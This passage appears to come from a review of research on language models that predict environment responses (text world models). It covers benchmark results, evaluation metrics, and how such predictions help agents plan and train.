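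Tests also differ in how much the model has to write. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes models that write the complete next state from models that write only what changed. Writing the complete state suits text games with short replies. A web page can take thousands of tokens, but a click often changes only a few elements, so describing the change takes fewer tokens.

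### Thirty-one small games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They used 31 text games from ByteSized32, each built around a scientific or common-sense idea, such as the temperature of bath water. They changed the games to output the full state at every step, as a list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 received the current state, an action, the rules of the game and one or two examples, and had to write the next state. The task required no memory of earlier steps and no inference about hidden information.

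The researchers separated the direct effect of an action from what the environment then does by itself. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the environment then fills the cup. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with human-written rules.

| GPT-4 predicts | State changes | State stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 77.5% |
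| What the environment then does | 38.6% | 73.8% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% | 63.5% |

GPT-4 predicted simple on-off properties well. Its errors were mostly in properties that require arithmetic or knowledge of the world, such as temperature or a camera's aperture. When it had to predict both steps at once, it often failed to change properties that it could update correctly when asked only about the environment.

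Without any rules in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on changing states fell only from 59.9% to 54.1%. It apparently needed little instruction to predict the ordinary effects of taking or opening things. It depended more on the rules when predicting what the environment does by itself, and without them its accuracy on those changes fell to 24.4%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was not a reliable simulator, since a model that is right 59.9% of the time would complete ten steps without an error less than 1% of the time. Four of the researchers also did the task themselves for five games where GPT-4 did especially badly. They got 80% right and GPT-4 got 49%, but they had picked the examples so that GPT-4 would be right on about half.

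States that change are still harder to predict than states that stay the same. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes a language model trained on the same dataset by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct prediction. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points when the state stayed the same and by 8.9 points when it changed. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports a similar gap, which it calls the "state-change cliff", for seven leading models across 167 environments.

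### Exact match in five environments

*From Word to World*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), is a much larger study, and it includes models trained for the task. It covers five environments:

- ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with tasks such as measuring the melting point of tin
- TextWorld, the generator of text games by Côté and colleagues
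- WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description
- StableToolBench, a set of online services that programs can call, such as a directory of bank codes.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the first four environments and recorded 40,000 trajectories in each, except WebShop, where they recorded 70,000. They kept the failed attempts. For StableToolBench they used 160,000 public pairs of requests and responses. They then fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's replies. For comparison, they asked seven commercial models for the same predictions, with either zero or three examples in the prompt.

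Their main score is *exact match*, the percentage of predictions that are identical to the real reply and also correctly indicate whether the agent has completed the task. The table shows some of these scores, first without examples and then with three.

| Environment | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.5, 56.9 | 35.1, 67.1 | 64.7, 77.0 | 99.9 |
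| SciWorld | 45.8, 49.0 | 13.1, 49.4 | 56.8, 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 7.9, 14.1 | 9.2, 44.3 | 17.7, 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.2, 64.6 | 46.1, 65.9 | 58.8, 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 48.9 |

GPT-5's exact-match accuracy on SciWorld rose from 13% to 49% after it saw three examples. A model cannot learn much about how a laboratory works from three examples, but it can learn the game's phrasing, for instance that opening a door produces "The door is now open." So GPT-5 must have lost many points for wording. Wording probably does not explain the whole rise, because the examples can also teach some real facts about the dynamics, such as how the game responds to a command it does not recognise. Without examples, GPT-5 had the lowest score of the seven commercial models on both ALFWorld and SciWorld, even below GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. With three examples,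 it came second on ALFWorld. Exact match without examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned about an environment.

Exact match has the same weakness in TextWorld, which describes things in many different ways. In one recorded game, the player examined a door and the game replied "it is what it is, a wooden door". The fine-tuned model had predicted a reply saying that the door looked well-built. This counts as an error, though the difference doesn't matter to the player. Li and colleagues therefore treat exact match in TextWorld as a lower limit on accuracy.

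Measures looser than exact match can be too generous. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned Qwen model scores 79% on word overlap but 49% on exact match. Asked for the codes of Japanese banks, a model returned a neatly formatted list of invented banks with codes such as 01234567. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that two standard measures of text similarity hardly varied between models that behaved very differently, and they asked another language model to grade the predictions instead. *MemWM* (2026) proposes checking whether a prediction preserves the facts that matter for the agent's behaviour.

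The scores of nearly 100% in ALFWorld and SciWorld depend partly on the prompt. It gave the text world model a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards, which the agent could not see. Without that description, the model would have to guess what the agent finds when it opens a cupboard.

### More data and larger models

In ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench, and larger models were clearly better at both. This would be expected if the first three environments follow a limited set of rules, while WebShop and StableToolBench also depend on many separate facts.

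When data were scarce, with 1,000 trajectories from each environment, a model trained on several environments together was more accurate than models trained on each one separately, especially in TextWorld and WebShop, although it did worse on StableToolBench. The ALFWorld models also worked in rooms with new layouts and in types of room missing from the training data. Since the prompt listed where everything was, this shows that the models had learned general rules for moving and using objects, but not that they could guess an unfamiliar layout.

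### Whole games inside the model

Exact match tests one reply at a time, after a history that really happened. To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues had agents play whole games against the fine-tuned models, which had to continue from their own earlier replies. They then entered the agents' commands into the real environment to see whether they would have worked there. The *consistency ratio* compares this with how the same agent does when it plays in the real environment:

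consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed commands / success rate in the real environment

Suppose an agent completes 50 out of 100 tasks in the real environment. It then plays the same tasks inside the model, and 40 of its command sequences from those runs work in the real environment. The ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. The table gives averages over seven agents for the Qwen world model.

| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success inside the model | Success of replayed commands | Consistency ratio |
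|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama model had ratios of 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76.

These ratios do not follow the exact-match scores. In TextWorld, the Qwen model matched only 71% of replies. If every mismatch ruined a game, only about 3% (0.706^10) of ten-step games would survive, so most of the mismatches must have been harmless. WebShop had a higher exact-match score but a much lower ratio. Its serious errors were in the search results, which determine what the agent can do next.

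The model's errors also differed between the two environments. In TextWorld, the model sometimes made games too easy to win. GPT-4o-mini won every game inside the model, but only 69% of its command sequences worked in the real game. In WebShop, agents did worse inside the model, where GPT-5 completed 33% of its tasks, compared with 51% on the real site.

Li and colleagues repaired the WebShop rollouts by starting them with real search results, which raised the consistency ratio for the GPT-4o agent from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model had evidently learned how the site responds to clicks on products and options. It could not reliably predict search results because they depend on the site's catalogue, which is part of the hidden state and does not appear in the history. Starting with real results put the relevant part of the catalogue into the text.

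The consistency ratio has its own weaknesses. A model can easily get a perfect ratio with an agent that nearly always fails. GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed 7.69% of ALFWorld tasks in the real environment, inside the Qwen model and on replay, which gives a ratio of 1.00. The ratio can also exceed 1 if an agent happens to do better inside the model. And it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the results of commands that the agent never tried.

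### A world model trained on one player

All of the trajectories so far came from GPT-4o. To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 SciWorld trajectories each. One model's trajectories all came from GPT-4o, while the other's came in equal parts from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Four other agents, whose trajectories were in neither training set, then played SciWorld with each model simulating the environment.

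| Agent | Trained on GPT-4o only | Trained on four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average consistency ratio | 0.83 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent, improved most. The researchers explain that weak agents take actions that do not fit the task, leading to situations that GPT-4o rarely reached. A model trained only on GPT-4o's interactions has seen few examples of what happens in those situations.

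The evidence is weaker than the ratios make it look. GPT-4o-mini's replayed commands succeeded in 6.2% of tasks with one model and 10.3% with the other, or about 12 and 20 of the 200 test games, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four agents, the average success rate of replayed commands was 33.3% with the first model and 33.7% with the second. The average ratio rose mainly because it counts GPT-4o-mini equally with the other agents, which succeeded much more often. Claude's own ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the mixed data included its trajectories. More data from GPT-4o alone also helped GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio was 0.70 in the model trained on 40,000 GPT-4o trajectories.

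If the effect is real, it shows that a learned dynamics model depends on the behaviour policy because the policy determines which commands and situations the training data covers. With enough examples of each, this dependence would disappear.

In SciWorld, GPT-4o had less information about the starting state than the world model did, so its commands could not reveal hidden facts that the world model lacked. The result is therefore not evidence of the confounding that affects transcripts by informed writers. The experiment also does not show that the world model's prediction for a given command depends on who seems to be typing it. Testing that would require giving the model the same history and command while varying only what the text says about the player. For this comparison, the researchers report success rates, not the accuracy of individual replies.

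### Checking a purchase and making practice data

On the real WebShop site, an agent that buys the wrong product cannot undo the purchase. Li and colleagues used a world model to check each purchase in advance. The agent bought the product if the model predicted success and otherwise kept shopping, up to a maximum number of checks. All seven agents did better, most by 1 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4-turbo gained the most, rising from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but it reached only 25.6% with up to fifty.

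The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the conversation and therefore how the agent acts. Another possible reason is that each check gives the model another chance to approve a bad purchase by mistake. Some of the gain may come simply from making the agent look further before it buys.

A second test used the world model to produce practice data. The researchers fine-tuned one agent on 1,000 successful trajectories collected inside the model and another on 1,000 from the real environment. The two agents performed about equally well in both SciWorld and WebShop. WebShop's consistency ratio was low, but agents' commands succeeded nearly as often when replayed there as they had inside the model (20.1% and 21.8%), so the trajectories that the model counted as successes were probably mostly sound. Agents also achieved higher success rates in ALFWorld and SciWorld if they trained to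 predict the environment's replies before they trained to act.

### Predicting what a program does

Running programs are convenient environments to study because their state is exact and easy to record. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model partly on recordings of Python programs. Each executed line is an action, and the values of the program's variables afterward are the observation. If x is 3 and the next line is "y = x + 1", the model has to predict that y becomes 4. The team recorded more than 120 million functions this way. They also trained the model on 3 million trajectories of agents working on software, including failed attempts, to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's output.

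On CruxEval, a test that asks what a short Python function returns, the Code World Model was right 58% of the time when it had to give the result immediately in its trace format, and 88% when it wrote out every step. It predicted about 97% of the intermediate states exactly. Reasoning in ordinary language raised accuracy to 94% but took more than twice as many tokens.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, looked for the causes of the remaining errors. String outputs made up 73% of the wrong answers on CruxEval but only 46% of all outputs. In a separate test, the model made no errors when it applied five operations in a row to numbers, lists and other non-string data, but it was right 25% of the time with five string operations. The likely cause is that the tokens for a piece of text change with the characters around it, so the model may not find a short string inside a longer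 one.

Rahmani also had the model follow long series of commands that shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 commands. In most failures, the model had written the wrong next command, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 commands. The model therefore predicted the effects of commands much better than its unaided runs suggested. The task was easier in one respect than most text environments, because the text showed all five values after every command.

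### What pretraining supplies and what further training adds

None of the commercial models in these comparisons is a base model, so their scores without examples reflect both pretraining and post-training. The Meta team's tests on smaller models come closer to isolating pretraining. The team trained several 8-billion-parameter models on the same amount of data but varied what it contained. A model trained without recordings of running programs was right on about 45% of CruxEval, compared with 74% for one trained with them. Training on ordinary code had taught the models a good deal about what programs do, and the recordings added much more.

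Explicit training on transitions is not always necessary, though. When asked whether a program would ever stop, the Code World Model was right 94% of the time with reasoning, and so was Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated the effect of correct training data from the effect of training itself. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and had another language model judge whether its predictions correctly described the effect of an action. They then trained versions of it by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for predictions that resembled the true next observation, another for predictions that resembled an observation from some other moment, and a third at random.

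| Training | Correct in ALFWorld | Correct in SciWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 71.7% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 33.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 10.1% |

In SciWorld, the improvement clearly came from the true observations. In ALFWorld, random rewards produced more than half of the improvement, which means much of it was not new knowledge about the household. The training may have made the model better at using what it had already learned.

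These ALFWorld scores are far below the fine-tuned Qwen model's 99.9% exact match, even though a judge allows more variation in wording than exact match does. One reason may be that Che and colleagues' model had only the history, without a list of what was in the closed cupboards.

Ashok and colleagues compared fine-tuning with *retrieval*, which leaves the model unchanged but adds the five most similar recorded transitions to its prompt. They tested four models in five environments, two of them conversational, and had another model grade the predictions from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning beat prompting without examples for every model in every environment, but no fine-tuned model scored above 6.5. In WebShop, the largest model scored 4.0 without examples, 4.3 with five random examples, 5.8 with retrieval and 6.4 after fine-tuning. Retrieval therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement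 that fine-tuning did. This suggests that much of what fine-tuning adds is information about the specific environment, which a model can also use when it is in the prompt. The scores may be low partly because the models saw only the latest observation and the action.

### Models of late 2026

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most released between April and September 2026, on 1,632 items from software, business tools, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item gives a history and an action, and the researchers obtained the correct reply by running the action in a real program. The models received no training on these environments. Fixed rules compare each prediction with the real reply, and a language model judges cases the rules cannot settle, such as a correct result in different words.

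OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 26.4%. Claude refused 675 items because of its safeguards against cyberattacks. These refusals count as failures, and Claude was right on about 45% of the remaining items. There were 631 items that no model solved.

Two models built as text world models did poorly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* scored 14.5%, and a model from Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, scored 5.2%. The researchers did not test the models these two were trained from, so the scores do not show whether the specialized training helped.

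Accuracy depended strongly on how far the effects of an action reached.

| Effect of the action | Average success of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 43.5% |
| Changes one thing that the action names | 27.1% |
| Changes several things that the action names | 27.5% |
| Also changes things that the action does not name | 5.1% |

This resembles GPT-4's trouble with cups that fill by themselves, but the comparison is less controlled. Nearly all the items in the last row are long artificial audits, in which the model has to work out many values from hundreds of earlier turns and fails if any value is wrong. Average success fell from 42% to 11% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, but the drop disappeared when items built from the same template were compared, so distance alone may not be the cause. Each item tests only one reply after a true history, so the benchmark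 does not measure how well these models sustain a rollout.

Many of the wrong predictions would look reasonable to someone who had not read the history. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft another charge for a banana. The attempt failed because the player had already used up a quota set eleven turns earlier.

In one audit, the model had to decide whether to allow a series of requests based on a number that changed 49 times over 720 turns and never appeared in the text. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number was 89. Grok 4.6 calculated 262 and wrongly refused the first request, although it applied all the rules correctly to that number. The random-walk taxi model failed in a similar way when it lost track of its position. GPT-6 Astra passed 56 of the 76 audits of this kind.

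## Do such predictions help an agent plan or learn?

On *GlobeBench*, the best model of late 2026 predicted about half of the replies correctly, and small models fine-tuned on a single environment have sometimes predicted nearly all of them. An agent could use such predictions to compare actions before taking one, or to practise without access to the real environment.

If the agent then does better, the predictions may have given it useful information about the environment. The improvement could also come from the extra computation used to write predictions before each action, or from the extra training involved in practising on them. To separate these causes, researchers can change only the quality of the predictions, or give the agent the same amount of computation or training without them.

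### One model as policy, dynamics model and judge

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used a single language model, LLaMA-33B, for every part of a planner. They call the method Reasoning via Planning (RAP). In Blocksworld, one of their tests, the player has to stack blocks in a given order, and the state is a written description of where the blocks are. One prompt makes the model a policy, which gives the probability of each legal move, and another makes it a dynamics model, which predicts how a move would change the description. The reward for a move combines the logarithm of its probability with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. In other tasks, the reward includes the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its own step is correct.

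RAP then searches a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the current state and follow moves already in the tree, always taking the one with the highest value of Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).
2. At the edge of the tree, predict the state that each possible move would lead to, and add these states to the tree.
3. Continue from one of them with predicted moves and states until the goal or a depth limit.
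4. Use the rewards along the path to update Q for every move on it.

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward from move a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there, and w sets how much it explores. Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. It has tried one move eight times, with a Q of 0.6, and another move twice, with a Q of 0.3. The first scores about 1.14 and the second about 1.37, so the search tries the second move again despite its lower estimate.

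The table shows how often each method solved puzzles that need two, four or six moves.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 search rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 search rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Sampling ten plans barely helped, so more attempts alone do not explain RAP's success. But unlike the plain planning method, RAP searched only legal moves and compared each predicted state with the goal. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the predicted states themselves.

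In a test on school mathematics problems, extra sampling explained most of RAP's improvement over a single attempt. Here an action is asking a smaller question, and the state is the set of values found so far. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% of the problems with one attempt and 46.8% with a majority vote over ten attempts. RAP reached 51.6% with a vote over ten search rounds, so voting alone achieved more than three quarters of the gain. Each round of RAP also uses more computation than an ordinary attempt, because the model considers several questions and answers each several times.

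### Looking ahead on the web

Unlike a Blocksworld player, a web agent may be unable to undo an action, such as placing an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, therefore had an agent, WebDreamer, predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. A language model proposes several actions and discards irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a world model describes in a few sentences how the page would change. GPT-4o then scores the predicted outcome as 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for progress or 0 for a mistake. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

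The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with different world models. VisualWebArena consists of copies of three websites, and the other two tests use real ones.

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

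On VisualWebArena, an agent that tried actions on the site itself and then reset it completed 26.2% of the tasks. It completed slightly more than WebDreamer but took about four times as long, and users can't reset a real shopping site. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the agent without a world model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, built a similar agent with a separately trained predictor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 recorded steps to describe what an action would change on a page. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, using the predictor raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. The agents could take at most five actions per task. An ordinary GPT-4o agent with up to 30 actions succeeded 13.1% of the time, so allowing more actions helped less than predicting their effects.

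### Better predictions or more computation?

Both groups tested whether scoring actions was enough without predicting their outcomes. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had GPT-4o score each action directly, the agent did only slightly better than one that did no scoring. This version also used less computation, so the result doesn't show whether the content of the predictions mattered or only the extra computation used to write them.

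The comparison between Qwen2-VL-7B and Dreamer-7B is more informative because the two models are the same size. Gu and colleagues made Dreamer-7B by training Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million web interactions, which a program had collected by clicking and typing more or less at random. Dreamer-7B did better by only 4 to 11 tasks per test, but it did better on all three tests, and extra computation cannot explain the differences.

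Chae and colleagues found a similar pattern on 200 WebArena tasks. Their agent succeeded in 22.0% of them with the trained predictor and 18.0% with no predictions, a difference of only eight tasks. It succeeded in 17.5% with predictions from an untrained GPT-4o-mini, the model that also proposed the actions. The agent did worst, at 14.5%, when they trained the predictor to write out the whole next page instead of the changes. Most of a page is irrelevant to which link to click, so this looks like a case of objective mismatch.

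A third approach matches the computation directly. *Imagine-then-Plan* compared agents that looked ahead with agents that used a similar amount of computation to revise an action, make several attempts or choose among several candidates, without predicting future states. The agents that looked ahead beat the best of the others by 5.0 points with prompting alone and by 10.4 points with training. This is good evidence that predicting outcomes can help more than using similar computation for other forms of deliberation.

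Predictions may not need to be accurate to help an agent. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a simulation written by the agent's own model mostly restates what the model already encodes about each action. If so, WebDreamer with GPT-4o benefits because writing out an outcome puts relevant knowledge into the text, where the scorer can use it. Another model's predictions can add new knowledge. In the same study, simulations written by a 27-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 5.0 points. Dreamer-7B's success fits this explanation, since its training gave it knowledge of web pages that GPT-4o may have lacked.

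The environment can also supply new information. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) lets the simulator read from the real environment but not change it. An agent could then look up a shop's actual stock before simulating a purchase. The real search results that repaired the WebShop rollouts also supplied information from the environment.

### Looking further ahead

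WebDreamer worked best when it predicted only one step. With two or three steps, it still did better than an agent without predictions, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that the model often generated a helpful next action that was not available on the predicted page. In the key game, a similar error would be to follow every possible first command with "open door" and predict that the door opens, which would make all the first commands look equally good.

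A prediction's usefulness for planning also depends on its form. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues report that WebDreamer's short descriptions of changes worked about as well as full page code for choosing the next action, but got worse fastest as the horizon grew. A short description is enough to judge one click, but it leaves out the buttons the agent would need for the next one.

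Long searches are also slow when a language model writes every state token by token. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to predict a numerical representation of the next state, then looked up the closest known state. Each prediction takes about 0.17 milliseconds once the state representations are stored. On puzzles the network had trained on, the correct state was among its first five choices out of 128 in 99.7% of cases. On unfamiliar kinds of puzzle this fell to 6.6%, little better than the 3.9% expected by chance. The network is fast enough for long searches, but it lacks the broad knowledge that makes a language model attractive as a world model.

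### Agents that misuse a perfect simulator

A good simulator does not help if the agent uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment to try out actions in, and let them decide when to simulate. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes and controlling a robot arm.

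Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

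Some agents simulated repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, simulated steps count towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real steps left. This may account for part of the loss.

Chae and colleagues got a very different result when they supplied the outcomes automatically. GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page each action would lead to. WebDreamer and RAP likewise use a fixed program to decide what to simulate and to compare the results. Current models seem better at judging outcomes they are given than at deciding which outcomes to look up.

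### A simulator for seven kinds of environment

The most ambitious text world model so far is the one described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The Qwen team built two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. The models cover web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop computers and tools that programs offer through a standard called MCP. The team drew on more than 10 million trajectories from its own environments, public logs and earlier agents. They trained the models in three stages:

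1. *Continued pretraining* used ordinary next-token prediction on trajectories and on specialist texts about subjects such as law and medicine. The team left most replies that merely echoed the agent's command out of the loss, because a model learns little from predicting them.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning* taught the models to reason in writing before each prediction. The team generated three attempts per example and kept the best if it was good enough, which left 7,094 examples.
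3. *Reinforcement learning* rewarded accurate predictions. Nine tenths of the reward came from a language model acting as judge, and one tenth from programs that checked specific facts.

To measure the results, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 steps recorded in real environments. GPT-5.2 grades each prediction against the real reply on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The table shows scores out of 100.

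| Model | Search | Terminal | Software | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |

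The training clearly helped, especially for the smaller model, but the lead over GPT-5.4 is very small. Search was hardest for every model because search results depend on facts about a changing web. Predictions also earned points for good form, so the scores look higher than the 14.5% a Qwen-AgentWorld model achieved on *GlobeBench*, where a prediction has to be correct.

The team also tried the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone, starting from a model without the other world-model training. Its terminal score rose by 14.2 points, but its search and software scores also rose, by 11.8 and 11.5. Much of this improvement came within the first ten training steps. The team believes that the model learned general principles of how environments respond. But it can hardly have learned new facts about the web from terminal sessions, so it may mostly have learned to use its existing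 knowledge and to write replies that the judge scores highly.

### Practice inside the simulator

The Qwen team then used the large model as a practice environment for smaller agents. In one experiment, they wrote 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, files and schedules. A 35-billion-parameter agent practised on them by reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on the Claw-Eval test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the QwenClawBench test. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. This comparison is the study's best evidence that a better simulator produces a better agent, because both agents practised in a simulator and extra practice therefore cannot explain the difference.

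In other experiments, the simulator needed much more help. After an agent practised using MCP tools in an ordinary simulation, its score fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 software applications, and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on another test, MCPMark. The researchers then gave the simulator a description of each environment's hidden state, such as the contents of its databases, and instructions to cause errors or withhold some results. With practice in this simulation, the agent scored 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark.

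The hidden state should make the simulated replies more accurate, while the deliberate errors make the practice harder. The team introduced both together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The descriptions also came from successful runs in real environments, so this kind of practice still depended on real data.

For search, the team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, each with its own database of facts, and had the model simulate a search engine for them. The agent could not answer from memory, because the facts existed nowhere else. The simulated search results gave only part of an answer, so the agent had to open the pages. After training in these worlds, the agent's score for collecting facts from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same 60 training steps.

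The agent trained in the fictional worlds learned to open about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5, while the other learned to open only 1.5. The simulator was therefore more useful than the real search engine partly because its results differed from the real ones. The comparison covers only early training, and a live search engine modified to show shorter extracts might have worked just as well.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, a related system. Its simulator reasons step by step about what an action would do, drawing on a store of real and newly generated experience. DreamGym also generates new tasks that are difficult for the current agent. On WebArena, where reinforcement learning in the real environment is impractical, DreamGym did more than 30% better than every method it was compared with. In environments where real training is possible but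 costly, it matched two standard reinforcement learning methods using only synthetic interactions.

The second result is better evidence about the simulator, because the comparison agents learned from the real environment. It agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that 1,000 simulated trajectories trained an agent about as well as 1,000 real ones. But DreamGym also chooses the tasks, and choosing them well could make up for some inaccurate replies from the simulator.

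### Learning to predict before learning to act

An agent can also learn to predict replies without a separate simulator. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* first trains the agent's own network to predict what follows its actions, then trains it to act. The agent explores from situations in expert demonstrations, so it also sees situations that come late in a task. This training needs no rewards because the environment's reply is the training target. When the agent later acts, it does not have to write out predictions. In a second version, the agent reflects in writing on what it has tried.

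This adds data as well as a new objective. If the experts know where the key is, as the walkthrough writers do, the agent's own attempts show what happens when a player looks in the wrong place.

*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) tried the prediction task without an expert. The agent made four attempts at each task, and the researchers took three actions and the replies to them from the best attempt. This takes fewer resources than using an expert, but keeping only the best attempt discards many of the failures that a dynamics model could learn from.

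The Qwen team tested prediction as a warm-up on a much larger scale. They took a 35-billion-parameter model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and rewarded it for predicting single replies, without letting it take any actions. They tested it as an agent immediately afterwards.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
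| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The team attributes the gains to better predictions during the agent's reasoning. In one task, both versions of the model had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages. The original model wrongly predicted that the server would determine where to send a message before checking the recipient, and kept changing the wrong settings until time ran out. The trained model predicted the correct order and fixed the list of recipients. Across Terminal-Bench, the share of correct predictions in the models' reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

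These improvements are large, but the team compared the trained model only with its own starting point, and reinforcement learning on another reasoning task might have helped too. In the team's other experiment, the released version of the same model, which had presumably been through ordinary reinforcement learning, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval, about the same as the model with the warm-up. Prediction training may therefore teach much of what ordinary agent training teaches instead of adding to it. A fairer test would include the random-reward and mismatched-reply controls that Che and colleagues used.

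Some evidence suggests that training an agent to predict can add to the gains from training it to act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites ECHO, a method that penalises an agent for poor predictions of terminal output while it learns to act by reinforcement learning. ECHO roughly doubled the agent's success on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

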